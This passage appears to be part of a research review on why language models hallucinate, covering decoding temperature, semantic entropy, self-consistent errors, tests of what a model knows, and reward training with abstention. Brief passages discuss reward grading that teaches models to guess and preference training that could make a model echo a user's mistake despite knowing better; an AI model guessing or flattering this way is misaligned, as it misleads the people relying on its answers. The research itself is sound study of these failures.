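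Older work suggested that sampling matters more. Lee and colleagues (2022) found in *Factuality Enhanced Language Models for Open-Ended Text Generation* that nucleus sampling produced more factual errors than greedy decoding. Nucleus sampling picks each token at random from the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen limit, such as 0.9. Lee and colleagues proposed lowering that limit as a sentence goes on, because a random choice late in a sentence is more likely to introduce a factual error. They tested text-continuation models from before ChatGPT, so the result is a poor guide to how much sampling contributes to the errors of current assistants.

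### Measuring how much the answers vary

Researchers can also learn something from sampling without lowering the temperature, by asking the same question repeatedly and measuring how much the answers differ. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, published the best-known method in *Nature*. It has three steps:

1. Sample several answers to the question. Farquhar and colleagues used ten, at temperature 1.
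2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer to a question about France's capital. Another language model judges this.
3. Add up the probability of each group, $P(c)$, and compute the entropy:

$$SE = -\sum_c P(c)\ln P(c)$$

A simpler version uses the share of samples in each group as $P(c)$, so it works even when a company does not disclose token probabilities. With ten samples, the entropy ranges from 0 when all the answers mean the same thing to $\ln 10 \approx 2.3$ when they all differ in meaning.

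Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on 30 combinations of models and question sets, using LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They scored it by AUROC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher entropy than a randomly chosen right one. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect detector 1. Semantic entropy averaged 0.790, compared with 0.691 for ordinary entropy, which treats different wordings as different answers.

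The grouping sometimes fails. When LLaMA 2 answered a question about the launch of BSkyB's digital service, some answers gave only the year, 1998, and others gave the full date, 1 October 1998. The method put the two kinds of answer in different groups and wrongly flagged a correct answer.

Semantic entropy detects what Farquhar and colleagues call confabulations, wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. In their example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes gives the right protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes G12D. They attribute confabulations to missing knowledge, but variation alone doesn't establish that. In the birth-month example, the model that most often answers June has an entropy of 1.03 and the one that most often answers July has 1.09. The method would therefore rate them about equally uncertain, although greedy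 decoding would make one always right and the other always wrong.

It also can't separate missing knowledge from a habit of guessing. Farquhar and colleagues set aside cases in which a model "lies" in pursuit of a reward as a different mechanism. But if correctness rewards have taught a model to guess whenever it doesn't know a birthday, its guesses will still differ from one sample to the next, as DeepSeek's three dates did. A model that learned to guess by imitating example answers would do the same.

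*From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) compared temperatures from 0.3 to 1.2 and found that higher ones generally spread the answers over more meanings but didn't consistently make the method better at detecting errors. Some of the extra variation was unrelated to hallucination.

### Wrong answers that stay the same

Some wrong answers hardly vary when a model is sampled repeatedly. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) called an error self-consistent if the greedy answer and 15 samples at temperature 0.5 all had the same wrong meaning. They counted such errors in Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, on TriviaQA and SciQ, a set of science questions. Compared with smaller models, larger ones made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about the same number of self-consistent errors or slightly more.

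Semantic entropy is almost useless for detecting self-consistent errors, which a model repeats across samples. For four models, Tan and colleagues measured AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92 when the errors varied and 0.36 to 0.54 when they were self-consistent. This is nearly true by definition, since semantic entropy looks for variation and these errors were chosen because they don't vary. It still matters to anyone who treats agreement between samples as evidence of truth. Huang and colleagues found that checking the agreement of ten samples from LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct removed only 22 of 324 high-confidence errors.

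But a model can give sixteen identical answers without being nearly certain. Suppose it gives a wrong answer 80% probability and the right one 20%. At temperature 0.5, the wrong answer's probability rises to about 94%, so it has about a 40% chance of coming up 15 times in a row. The sampling temperature therefore affects how many errors look stable. *HACK* (2025) likewise counted more high-certainty hallucinations in Mistral models when it computed semantic entropy at temperature 0.5 than at 1.

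Random sampling did not cause a self-consistent error, because the greedy answer is also wrong. The error has several other possible causes. The model may have learned a falsehood that is common in its training text, in which case it has plenty of information about the subject, but that information is wrong. It may lack the fact and answer from a strong association instead, for example by always naming the most famous author in a genre. Or post-training may have narrowed the spread of its answers, so that a guess that used to vary between samples is now always the same.

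Tan and colleagues leave the cause open, mentioning both misconceptions in the training data and biases from supervised training. One of their results counts somewhat against popular misconceptions as the main explanation. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. We would expect more overlap if both models had learned the same common falsehoods from the web, although the Llama model is five times as large and may have learned more of the right answers.

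### Early mistakes in long answers

A single badly sampled token can cause more errors in a long answer, because every later token depends on it. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) built three sets of questions on which ChatGPT and GPT-4 often gave a wrong answer and then supported it with at least one false claim, an effect they call snowballing. When shown these claims separately, ChatGPT identified 67% of them as wrong and GPT-4 identified 87%. The version published in 2024 also reports 94% for LLaMA2-70B-chat.

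These models could reject most of the false claims they had just made, so missing knowledge is a poor explanation for those claims. Whether random sampling caused them depends on how the answer began. Suppose a model is asked whether a number is prime, the right answer is "Yes", and the model assigns a probability of 60% to "Yes" and 40% to "No". Sampling at $T=1$ begins with "No" 40% of the time, and the explanation that follows may include an invented factor. Greedy decoding would avoid both errors. If "No" has the 60% probability instead, greedy decoding always begins with the wrong answer, and an invented factor can still follow.

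Zhang and colleagues found that snowballing persisted at higher temperatures and with beam search, which keeps several partial answers and looks for the most probable continuation. Standard beam search doesn't sample randomly, so unlucky sampling can't fully explain snowballing.

Counting false statements in long answers exaggerates the number of separate causes, because five false sentences may all follow from one early token. A better test would be to replace the first false statement with the true one and let the model continue from there. If the later errors disappear, they depended on the first, and the experimenter only has to find out whether sampling caused that one.

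### Models whose sampling users cannot control

Some companies don't let users choose greedy decoding. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), a study of language models taking a graduate economics exam, requested a temperature of 0 on every call, but OpenAI's reasoning models don't support the setting. A request sent directly to OpenAI returns an error. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, accepts the same request, but the setting has no effect, so a researcher could easily believe that the model was decoding greedily when it was still sampling.

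A hosted model may give different answers to the same prompt at temperature 0, even where the setting works. *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (2024) examined this on multiple-choice tasks. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) describes two of the causes. Servers process many users' requests in batches, and batch size can slightly change how the arithmetic rounds. Companies may also replace a model without announcing it or changing its name. Rounding matters most when the two most likely tokens have nearly equal probabilities, and *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that models whose token probabilities lie close to 0 or 1 are less sensitive to it.

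Differences in serving software can outweigh the effect of temperature. At temperature 0, Roig measured a fabrication rate for DeepSeek V3.1 of 14.4% on AMD hardware and 6.4% on Nvidia hardware. Raising the temperature on the Nvidia hardware increased the rate only to 8.4%. Roig suspects that the two sets of servers ran different versions of the same software. An experimenter can avoid most of these problems by running an open model on fixed hardware and software.

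For models that hide the temperature setting, repeated answers can still put a limit on decoding noise. In the SimpleQA experiment by Kalai and colleagues, withholding GPT-5's first answer whenever a second one disagreed lowered its accuracy from 49% to 42%, so on about 7% of questions the first answer was right and the second didn't match it. If GPT-5 gets a question right with probability $p$, that outcome has probability $p(1-p)$, and a wrong first answer has probability at most $1-p$. For any question with $p \ge 0.5$,

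$$1-p \le 2p(1-p).$$

Summed over all questions, at most about 14% of GPT-5's answers can be wrong answers to questions that it gets right at least half the time. Its first answers were wrong on 44% of questions, so at least two thirds of its false answers were to questions that it gets right less than half the time. The same calculation gives a minimum of roughly four fifths for Claude Opus 4.5, but under a third for Gemini 3 Pro, which is too low to be very informative. These estimates assume that the models compared their two answers correctly. They also miss cases in which the correct answer is the most likely one but has a probability below half, such as 40% against several wrong answers at 10% each. Greedy decoding would still help in those cases.

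## Tests of whether the model knew the answer

If a model gives a false answer even with greedy decoding, it may never have learned the fact, or it may have learned it and still answered wrongly. Some researchers try to tell these cases apart by controlling which facts a model sees in training. Others look for signs of the right answer in a model that has just given a wrong one. The work on training data starts from a theorem by Kalai and colleagues that links missing facts to the errors of base models.

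### Recognising true statements and writing them

The proof by Kalai and colleagues begins with a task that looks easier than writing, which they call Is-It-Valid. Half of the test items are valid statements from the training text, the other half are random plausible falsehoods, and a classifier has to tell them apart. Any base model can serve as the classifier because it gives every statement a probability. It accepts a statement $x$ if $\hat p(x) > 1/|\mathcal{E}|$ and otherwise rejects it, where $\hat p(x)$ is the model's probability of writing $x$ and $\mathcal{E}$ is the set of falsehoods.

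Suppose the classifier wrongly accepts some falsehoods. The model gives each of them a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, so the share of falsehoods accepted can't be larger than the probability that the model writes one of them.

Now suppose it wrongly rejects valid statements that make up 30% of the training text. A calibrated model puts about 30% of its probability on rejected statements. Valid statements can't account for much of that 30%, because there are few of them and each rejected one has a probability of at most $1/|\mathcal{E}|$. Most of it must therefore fall on falsehoods.

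Adding the two cases together gives

$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta.$$

Here $\text{err}$ is the probability that the model writes a falsehood when sampled at $T=1$, and $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the classifier's error rate. The calibration gap $\delta$ is the difference between the probability the model assigns to accepted statements and the share of the training text those statements make up. Kalai and colleagues argue that $\delta$ should be small after pretraining. If it were large, scaling those probabilities up or down would reduce the training loss, and training would probably have made that adjustment already.

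A version of this result for questions and answers covers the birthday example. A model with no information gives each date a probability of 1/365, which is below the cutoff of 1/364. The classifier therefore rejects every date and misjudges half of the test items. Since there are two valid responses, the true date and "I don't know", the model's error rate must be at least $1 - 2/364$, or over 99%.

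Errors can also come from a model that is too simple for the task. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a trigram model, which predicts each word from the previous two. It uses only "out of" to continue both "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of", so it gives the same probabilities for the next word in each. If the choice is between "her mind" and "his mind", it is wrong at least half the time, however many copies of each sentence are in its training text.

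### What facts seen once reveal about facts never seen

The theorem about rare facts needs stronger assumptions. It assumes that each question has one right answer, chosen at random and independently of the others, so nothing else in the text gives a clue to it. It also assumes that the training text contains no errors and that the questions follow the same distribution as the text, so a person who appears twice as often in the text also comes up twice as often in questions.

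Suppose the text contains 100 million statements of people's birthdays. Of these, 20 million are about people who appear once, and the other 80 million are about 4 million people who appear 20 times each. The share of facts seen once is 20%, because the theorem divides by the number of statements. (Dividing by the number of people would give 83%.)

If we remove one statement at random, there is a 20% chance that it was the only one about that person, in which case the remaining text does not contain the birthday. A new question is in almost the same position as the removed statement, so about 20% of new questions will be about people whose birthdays the model has never seen. This way of estimating what a sample has missed goes back to Alan Turing.

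With $s$ for the share seen once, $N$ for the number of training statements and $|\mathcal{E}|$ now for the number of wrong answers to a question, Kalai and colleagues prove that, with a probability of at least 99%,

$$\text{err} \ge s - \frac{2}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta.$$

In our example, the second term subtracts 0.5 percentage points and the third 1.5, so a perfectly calibrated model would be wrong on at least 18% of questions. With a million statements instead of 100 million, the same 20% share of facts seen once would guarantee an error rate of at least about 8%. The usual summary, that the error rate is at least the share of facts seen once, is accurate only for very large training sets.

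The theorem holds even if the model gets every once-seen birthday right. In the supplement to the *Nature* paper, Kalai and colleagues construct a calibrated learner that remembers every date it has seen, including those it saw only once, and assigns equal probability to all dates for everyone else. Its error rate in our example is about 20%, and all its errors are about people it has never seen. A real network may also forget some of the dates it saw once.

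The lower bound depends on calibration. If this learner instead outputs "I don't know" for everyone it hasn't seen, it makes no errors, but it also no longer matches text that always states a date. Its $\delta$ rises to 20%, and the lower bound falls to zero. Under the theorem, then, a base model's errors come from missing facts combined with an objective that makes the model imitate its training text. The theorem gives no useful bound for a chat model if post-training has made $\delta$ large, and it doesn't cover facts with a pattern, such as a birthplace that a surname makes easier to guess.

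### Changing how often a model sees a fact

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the predicted relationship by controlling how often each fact appeared in training. Their simplest models learned from 10,000 lists, each containing an actor, co-star, film, director, genre and year, and chose each item using only the one before it. As the share of facts seen only once rose from 0% to 100%, the share of the models' lists that were false rose from about 0% to about 50%. This is compatible with the theorem because $\delta$ also rose.

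Miao and Kearns then fine-tuned four small language models, two from the T5 family and two from GPT-2, on invented biographies. Each biography gave a name, birth date, home town, college, major, job and employer. The share of biographies seen once ranged from 15.5% to 99.8%, and lower shares again led to fewer false statements and faster learning. They connect this to a finding by Zucchet and colleagues, based on synthetic facts, that models learn facts sooner when some appear much more often than others.

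However, Miao and Kearns kept the total number of training examples fixed, so more repetition meant fewer different facts to learn. The experiment can't fully separate the effects of the two. The film models could also make errors by combining facts they had seen, such as by attaching the year of one comedy to another.

In another experiment, Miao and Kearns repeated 5% of the biographies ten times late in training. False statements in T5-Small's free writing fell by about 40%, while its accuracy when asked for a particular fact stayed about the same. The model seems to have written more often about the people it had learned best, without knowing more about anyone else. So fewer false statements in free writing don't show that a model has filled a gap in its knowledge. Late repetition increased false statements in both GPT-2 models, so the effect also depended on the type of model.

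Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, studied how learning new facts affects what a model already knows. They tested PaLM 2-S, a Google base model, on questions such as where a place is or who founded an organisation. They sorted the questions by whether the model could already answer them, fine-tuned it on different mixtures of known and unknown facts, and tested it on separate questions.

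Gekhman and colleagues found that their model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. When they fine-tuned it only on unknown facts and stopped early, it still correctly answered 95.6% of the test questions that it had always answered correctly before. After 50 passes through the data, by which time it had memorised the new facts, it answered 55.8% of those questions correctly. After the same amount of training on facts that it already partly knew, it answered 97.5% of them correctly.

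So the model got many questions wrong although its pretraining had taught it the answers. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning taught it a general habit of giving answers not based on what it had learned. Their evidence is that accuracy also fell on types of question that the fine-tuning didn't include. But the new facts may also have overwritten some old ones, and test accuracy can't separate these explanations.

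They also replaced the answers to the unknown training questions with "I don't know". The training set was half known and half unknown facts, and training again ran for 50 passes. With the original answers, the model answered every test question and got 61% wrong. With the replacements, it got 21% wrong and 34% right, down from 39%, and abstained on the rest. Both versions started with the same knowledge gaps and neither received a reward, so the difference in how often they abstained came from the training answers alone.

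### Wrong answers to questions the model usually gets right

Changing the training data is expensive, and companies rarely let outsiders do it. A cheaper method is to check whether a finished model can answer the same question under other conditions. Simhi, Herzig and colleagues did this with Mistral-7B-v0.3, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations* (2024).

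In one test, researchers gave each model three example questions with answers, then asked the test question six times, once with greedy decoding and five times at temperature 0.5. If all six answers were wrong, they counted the model as not knowing the answer. If all six were right, they counted it as knowing the answer and asked the question again with a different prompt. They left out questions with mixed results.

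There were four of these new prompts. "Truthful" asked for factual, precise answers, and "persona" made the request in the voice of an invented character. "Alice-Bob" contained typing errors and a story about a weak student who earns partial points for guessing. "Snowballing" began with three false answers to other questions. The table shows how often the models got a question wrong with these prompts after answering it correctly six times out of six.

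| Prompt | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Truthful | 4.0–5.3% | 8.2–11.9% |
| Persona | 4.1–5.9% | 9.0–12.6% |
| Alice-Bob | 4.2–6.4% | 9.0–13.9% |
| Snowballing | 10.6–18.3% | 15.7–23.5% |

Some correct answers became wrong even when the prompt asked for accuracy. Llama-3.1-8B had correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but it answered "Arctic fox" under this truthful prompt. The prompt also gave the model one example question instead of three, so the request for accuracy may not have caused the change.

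These percentages are shares of the questions that a model could answer reliably. They don't show what fraction of all its false answers it gave despite knowing the correct one, and the omitted middle group could be large.

Simhi and colleagues next added an instruction to be factual "regardless of any issues in the text". It corrected 9% to 51% of the errors the models had made despite knowing the answer, but only 0.8% to 3.2% of the errors the researchers had attributed to ignorance. Some of this difference comes from how the researchers chose the questions, since a model that was right six times and then wrong once would probably recover on some questions after any change of wording. The result is still useful in practice because it suggests that no rewording of the prompt will correct most of the errors attributed to ignorance.

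The errors also varied from model to model. On TriviaQA, the sets of questions that two models knew the answers to overlapped by about 0.8, where 1 means identical sets. The overlap in errors made despite knowledge was only between 0.1 and 0.36 across the comparisons that Simhi and colleagues report. A question that one model reliably gets wrong despite knowing the answer may therefore be a poor test of another model.

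### Answers a model can recognise but doesn't produce

A model might also have information about an answer that it almost never gives. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, looked for such cases in the post-trained versions of Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. They asked the models about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, because the answers are hard to guess. For each question, they collected one greedy answer and 1,000 answers sampled at temperature 1, and added the correct answer if the model hadn't given it.

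They defined knowledge by ranking. For each question, they paired every correct answer with every wrong one and counted how often a score based on the model put the correct answer higher:

$$K = \frac{\text{pairs with the correct answer ranked higher}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

One score was the probability that the model would write the answer. Another was the probability that it would reply "True" when shown an answer and asked whether it was correct. The second score worked better for every model and type of question, so these models were better at recognising right answers than at producing them. A third score, from a classifier that read the model's internal activations, did better still. Its average $K$ was 40% higher, in relative terms, than that of the best score based on the model's outputs. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama.

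On 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. On 9% of all questions, the model never produced the correct answer, but the classifier still ranked it above every wrong one. The share was 7.2% when counting only those questions where the model also gave the correct answer a probability below 1%. If the classifier does measure knowledge, repeated sampling can miss a fact that the model has stored.

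These cases also limit the gains from better selection. Choosing the answer the classifier scored highest among the 1,000 samples raised average accuracy from 21.2% with greedy decoding to 23.7%. Adding the correct answer to the candidates raised it to 32.0%.

### Putting the missing fact in the prompt

In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (July 2026), Hu, Tong and colleagues combined tests of knowledge with a control that supplied the facts. They wrote 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. Each question began with a description that could fit either scientist, then added a fact that ruled one out. For example, a description of a physicist who "did not formulate the theory of special relativity" fits Enrico Fermi but not Albert Einstein.

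Hu and colleagues first asked the models the main question with only the two scientists' names. They also asked separately about the deciding fact for each scientist, with no web search. As a control, they repeated the main question with both scientists' profiles in the prompt. In the table, "both facts known" means the model answered both separate questions correctly.

| Model and setting | Error rate, names only | Errors with both facts known | Errors with neither known | Error rate with profiles |
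|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low thinking | 23.9% | 60.7% | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high thinking | 6.2% | 36.3% | 5.0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Chat | 37.2% | 55.1% | 1.9% | 3.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Reasoner | 10.6% | 45.3% | 5.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, low thinking | 2.5% | 78.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, high thinking | 3.2% | 80.4% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2, low thinking | 11.8% | 57.6% | 3.5% | 0% |
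| GPT-5.2, high thinking | 10.3% | 53.0% | 2.7% | 0% |

The two middle columns are shares of each model's errors. In the remaining errors, the model knew only one of the two facts. Since there were only two candidates, knowing one fact might often have been enough to choose correctly.

The profiles removed nearly all the errors, so the models could compare the scientists when given the facts. But the separate questions suggest that Claude often knew the facts already. With low thinking and no profiles, it made 699 errors, about 424 of them on questions where it could state both facts. With profiles, it made only five errors in total, so the profiles must have removed at least about 419 of those 424.

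If an error disappears when the fact is in the prompt, the model may have lacked the fact or may have had it but not used it. If the error remains, a missing fact can't be the whole explanation. Hu and colleagues tested models on 500 everyday choices in which the prompt contained the deciding information. In their motivating example, someone asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away, and many models recommend walking, which leaves the car at home. Error rates on the 500 questions ranged from 3.6% for Gemini to 36.4% for DeepSeek Chat.

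Hu and colleagues attribute these errors to associations that are common in training text and override the deciding detail. In their data, every model made fewer errors when the wrong candidate was the more famous scientist, which rules out the simplest version of this explanation, that models just prefer the more famous scientist. Hu and colleagues could not measure how often particular associations appeared in the training data, so the more specific version remains a hypothesis.

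Random sampling may also have contributed, since Hu and colleagues mostly used the models' default decoding settings. A model can answer both separate questions correctly and then sample an unlikely wrong answer to the main one. Their study doesn't cover facts that a model invents because it lacks the right ones, or failures to abstain, so its percentages don't measure how many ordinary hallucinations occur even though the model knows the answer. Gemini's low error rate is hard to compare with the others because Gemini helped write the scientist questions.

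### What counts as knowing

These results all depend on a rule for deciding what a model knows. In their 2024 fine-tuning study, Gekhman and colleagues asked each question with ten different prompts, each containing four example questions. For each prompt, they took one greedy answer and 16 samples at temperature 0.5, for a total of 170 answers per question.

PaLM 2-S's greedy answer was right with all ten prompts for 24% of questions and with only some of them for another 23%. For 17%, only a sampled answer was ever right, and for 36%, no answer was. The model therefore knew 24% of the answers if knowing requires the greedy answer to be right with every prompt, 47% if one prompt is enough, and 64% if sampled answers also count.

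One of their questions asks what kind of work Scott McGrew does. The correct answer is "journalist". The model's greedy answers included "film director" and "actor" and were never right, but "journalist" appeared among the samples. The same question changes class as the rule changes:

| Rule | Does the model know McGrew's job? |
|---|---|
| At least one of 170 attempts is right | Yes |
| At least one of ten greedy answers is right | No |
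| All ten greedy answers are right | No |
| One greedy answer and five samples, all right or all wrong | No if all six are wrong; otherwise left out |

The last row is the rule that Simhi and colleagues used, and its result depends partly on luck. Suppose the greedy answer is wrong and each sample has a 2% chance of being right. Five samples will all be wrong about 90% of the time, so this rule will usually count the model as not knowing the answer. With 160 samples, at least one will be right about 96% of the time, and the most generous rule will count the model as knowing it. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) uses the same four categories as the 2024 study but only 20 attempts per question, so a question could be classified as known in one study and unknown in the other, even with the same model.

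Giving the model more attempts makes a test less likely to overlook a fact the model knows, but more likely to count a lucky guess as knowledge. A model that picks birth months at random will almost certainly name the right one at least once in 160 tries. If it guesses both day and month, it has about a 36% chance of being right at least once in 160 tries and a 94% chance in 1,000. Requiring the greedy answer to be right avoids most of this problem, but misses facts that the model produces only some of the time.

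Gekhman and colleagues checked whether the model lacked the facts they had classified as unknown. After fine-tuning, it answered at most 3.2% of the unknown test questions correctly, which suggests that it did lack most of those facts. When they used fewer than ten prompts to sort the questions, accuracy on the supposedly unknown ones was higher, so the shorter test had misclassified some known facts as unknown.

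The ranking definition in *Inside-Out* does not count a single lucky guess as knowledge, but its results depend on the score used to rank the answers. Gekhman and colleagues asked Gemma which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus made by Volvo Buses. B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. They compared two correct answers with four wrong ones, making eight pairs. Ranking the answers by the probability that Gemma would write them put three pairs in the right order, so $K = 0.375$. Adjusting that probability for the length of the answer gave 0.25, asking Gemma whether each answer was correct gave 0.625, and the classifier gave 1, which means complete knowledge.

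The amount of thinking a model does before answering also affects how much it appears to know. In the scientist study by Hu and colleagues, Claude tested as knowing both facts for 76% of questions with low thinking and 86% with high thinking. Its stored knowledge was presumably the same in both cases, so the test with low thinking must have failed to detect some of it.

An experimenter should therefore fix the rule before looking at the errors and report the results for several cutoffs. If most errors still count as ignorance at every cutoff, the knowledge-gap account has good support. If the result changes with the cutoff, the experiment hasn't shown how many errors came from missing knowledge.

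### Why an error despite knowledge doesn't point to reward

When a model gives a false answer although it has the right one, missing knowledge alone can't explain the error. Such cases don't support the reward account either, because binary grading encourages guessing only when the model lacks the answer, not replacing a correct answer with a false one. If anything, training on binary scores should make the model better at producing what it knows.

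The study by Simhi and colleagues supports the same point if it used base models, which have had no post-training. The model names it lists are those of the base versions. If those were the versions used, changing the prompt was enough to make models answer wrongly despite knowing the right answer, even though no one had trained them with rewards for their answers.

If raters favour agreement, preference training could still teach a model to repeat a user's mistake even when it knows the right answer. To test this, researchers would have to find questions that the model answers correctly when the user expresses no opinion, then compare versions trained with and without the raters' preference for agreement.

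## Training the same model under different rewards

To find out whether reward makes a model guess, researchers can train copies of one model on the same questions and change only how they score the answers. If one copy ends up abstaining and another ends up guessing, the scoring caused the difference. Several groups ran experiments like this in 2025 and 2026, mostly on open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters.

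### How group-relative policy optimisation works

Most of them used an algorithm called group-relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. It repeats four steps:

1. The model answers a training question several times, often eight, with random sampling switched on.
2. A grader scores each answer.
3. The algorithm compares each score with the others in the group, which gives the answer's advantage.
4. It makes the tokens of answers with a positive advantage more probable and those of answers with a negative advantage less probable.

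Two brakes limit the last step. One caps how much a single update can change a token's probability. The other is a penalty, the KL divergence, that grows as the model drifts away from a reference copy, usually the model as it was before this training. Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, give the usual formula for the advantage of answer $i$ with score $r_i$:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

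Suppose a model answers a question four times. One answer is right, two are wrong and the last is "I don't know". Binary grading scores them 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. The right answer has an advantage of $0.75/0.433 = +1.73$, and the other three each have $-0.58$. The update therefore discourages the abstention as much as each wrong answer.

If the model never gets the question right and each wrong answer scores −1, the three errors score −1 each and the abstention scores 0. The mean is −0.75, so the abstention has an advantage of +1.73 and each error has an advantage of −0.58. The table adds the two remaining combinations.

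| Four answers | Scores | Right | Wrong | Abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One right, two wrong, one abstention | 1, 0, 0, 0 | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| One right, two wrong, one abstention | 1, −1, −1, 0 | +1.51 | −0.90 | +0.30 |
| Three wrong, one abstention | 0, 0, 0, 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| Three wrong, one abstention | −1, −1, −1, 0 | – | −0.58 | +1.73 |

The third row shows that binary grading doesn't always favor guessing over abstaining. If every answer in a group is either wrong or an abstention, all of them get the same score and the algorithm learns nothing from the group. Training discourages abstaining only when another answer in the group is correct. If the model guesses a birthday at random, only about 2% of groups of eight will contain a correct answer. Most of the pressure to answer must therefore come from questions the model can sometimes get right, and the habit of answering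 must then spread to questions it can't answer.

Dividing by the standard deviation also means that raising the penalty for an error from 1 point to 9 leaves every advantage in the last row unchanged. He, He and colleagues (2026) prove in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* that this happens in any group with only two different scores. They use this result to explain an experiment in which Wu and colleagues stated a confidence target in each training prompt and set the penalty to match, but the model behaved nearly the same at every target.

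He and colleagues dropped the division and gradually rescaled the rewards during training. Their version of Qwen3-4B-Base abstained on about 19% of questions at a target of 10% and about 49% at a target of 90%. When they put the division back, the abstention rates for different targets were again almost the same. Two training runs can therefore be nearly the same experiment even when their stated penalties are very different.

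A related distortion appears when a model has almost stopped answering. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, consider groups of responses with one answer and several abstentions. In a group of four, the answer has an advantage of +1.73 if it is right and −1.73 if it is wrong, whatever the penalty for a wrong answer. So training encourages answering whenever the model is right more than half the time, even if the penalty was meant to require 82% accuracy.

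### Raising the score for "I don't know"

In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (January 2026), Jha, Mahajan and colleagues varied the score for abstaining. They trained two small models, Granite-3.3-2B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Instruct, on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams, adding "I don't know" to the four options. A right answer always scored 1 and a wrong one −1, and the prompt always told the model to answer only if it was certain. The third column below gives the correctness threshold that follows from each abstention score.

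| Model | Score for abstaining | Threshold | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite | Untrained | – | 44.8% | 48.6% | 6.6% |
| Granite | −0.5 | 25% | 49.1% | 50.8% | 0% |
| Granite | −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4% | 46.4% | 7.0% |
| Granite | 0 | 50% | 15.0% | 6.0% | 78.0% |
| Granite | 0.3 | 65% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Qwen | Untrained | – | 65.4% | 27.3% | 7.3% |
| Qwen | −0.5 | 25% | 60.6% | 39.3% | 0% |
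| Qwen | −0.25 | 37.5% | 60.0% | 33.3% | 6.5% |
| Qwen | 0 | 50% | 55.7% | 27.0% | 16.0% |
| Qwen | 0.3 | 65% | 48.0% | 10.3% | 41.0% |

When "I don't know" scored −0.5, abstaining had no advantage over picking one of the four options at random, which also scores −0.5 on average, and both models stopped abstaining. When it scored 0.3, Granite abstained on every question. Changing this score was enough to move Granite from always answering to never answering.

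The models were more likely to abstain on questions they would have gotten wrong. When abstaining scored 0, Granite was right on about 71% of the questions it answered, compared with 47% when it had no option to abstain. Qwen reached 82% at the highest setting, up from 67.5%.

However, Qwen's run at 0.3 gave 17 percentage points fewer right answers than the untrained model, as well as 17 points fewer wrong ones. Its run at 0 gave about 10 points fewer right answers and just as many wrong ones as before training. Jha and colleagues conclude that moderate rewards reduce errors without a severe loss of accuracy, but at −0.25, their preferred setting for Granite, the results hardly differ from those of the untrained model. They tested on only about 100 questions, so each percentage could easily be off by 5 points or more.

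Training with a score of −0.25 for abstaining did not get Granite to abstain on open-ended maths problems. It abstained on 0.03% of them before training and 0% afterwards. At the initial rate, only about one group in 400 contains an abstention for the algorithm to reinforce. The share of wrong answers still fell from 54% to 34%, because the model had become better at maths.

Jha and colleagues got around this by first using supervised fine-tuning on examples in which they had replaced a random 30% of the answers with "I don't know". After further training with rewards, Granite abstained on 39% of the maths problems, answered 35% correctly and got 26% wrong. Here the model had to learn by imitation that it could abstain before rewards could reinforce abstaining.

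### Binary grading and models that already abstain

In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) test more directly whether binary grading makes models guess, because one of their models often abstained before they trained it. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on Natural Questions in several ways, including supervised fine-tuning on the correct answers, GRPO with binary grading, and GRPO with a three-way reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for an error. The three-way reward comes from TruthRL (Wei and colleagues, 2025), but the figures here are from Gao and colleagues' own runs.

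| Training | Llama: right | Llama: abstained | Llama: wrong | Qwen: right | Qwen: abstained | Qwen: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7% | 6.0% | 55.3% | 23.0% | 32.5% | 44.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 40.0% | 0% | 60.0% | 30.1% | 0% | 69.9% |
| Binary grading | 56.3% | 0% | 43.7% | 37.0% | 0% | 63.0% |
| Three-way reward | 34.9% | 53.6% | 11.5% | 11.9% | 83.0% | 5.1% |
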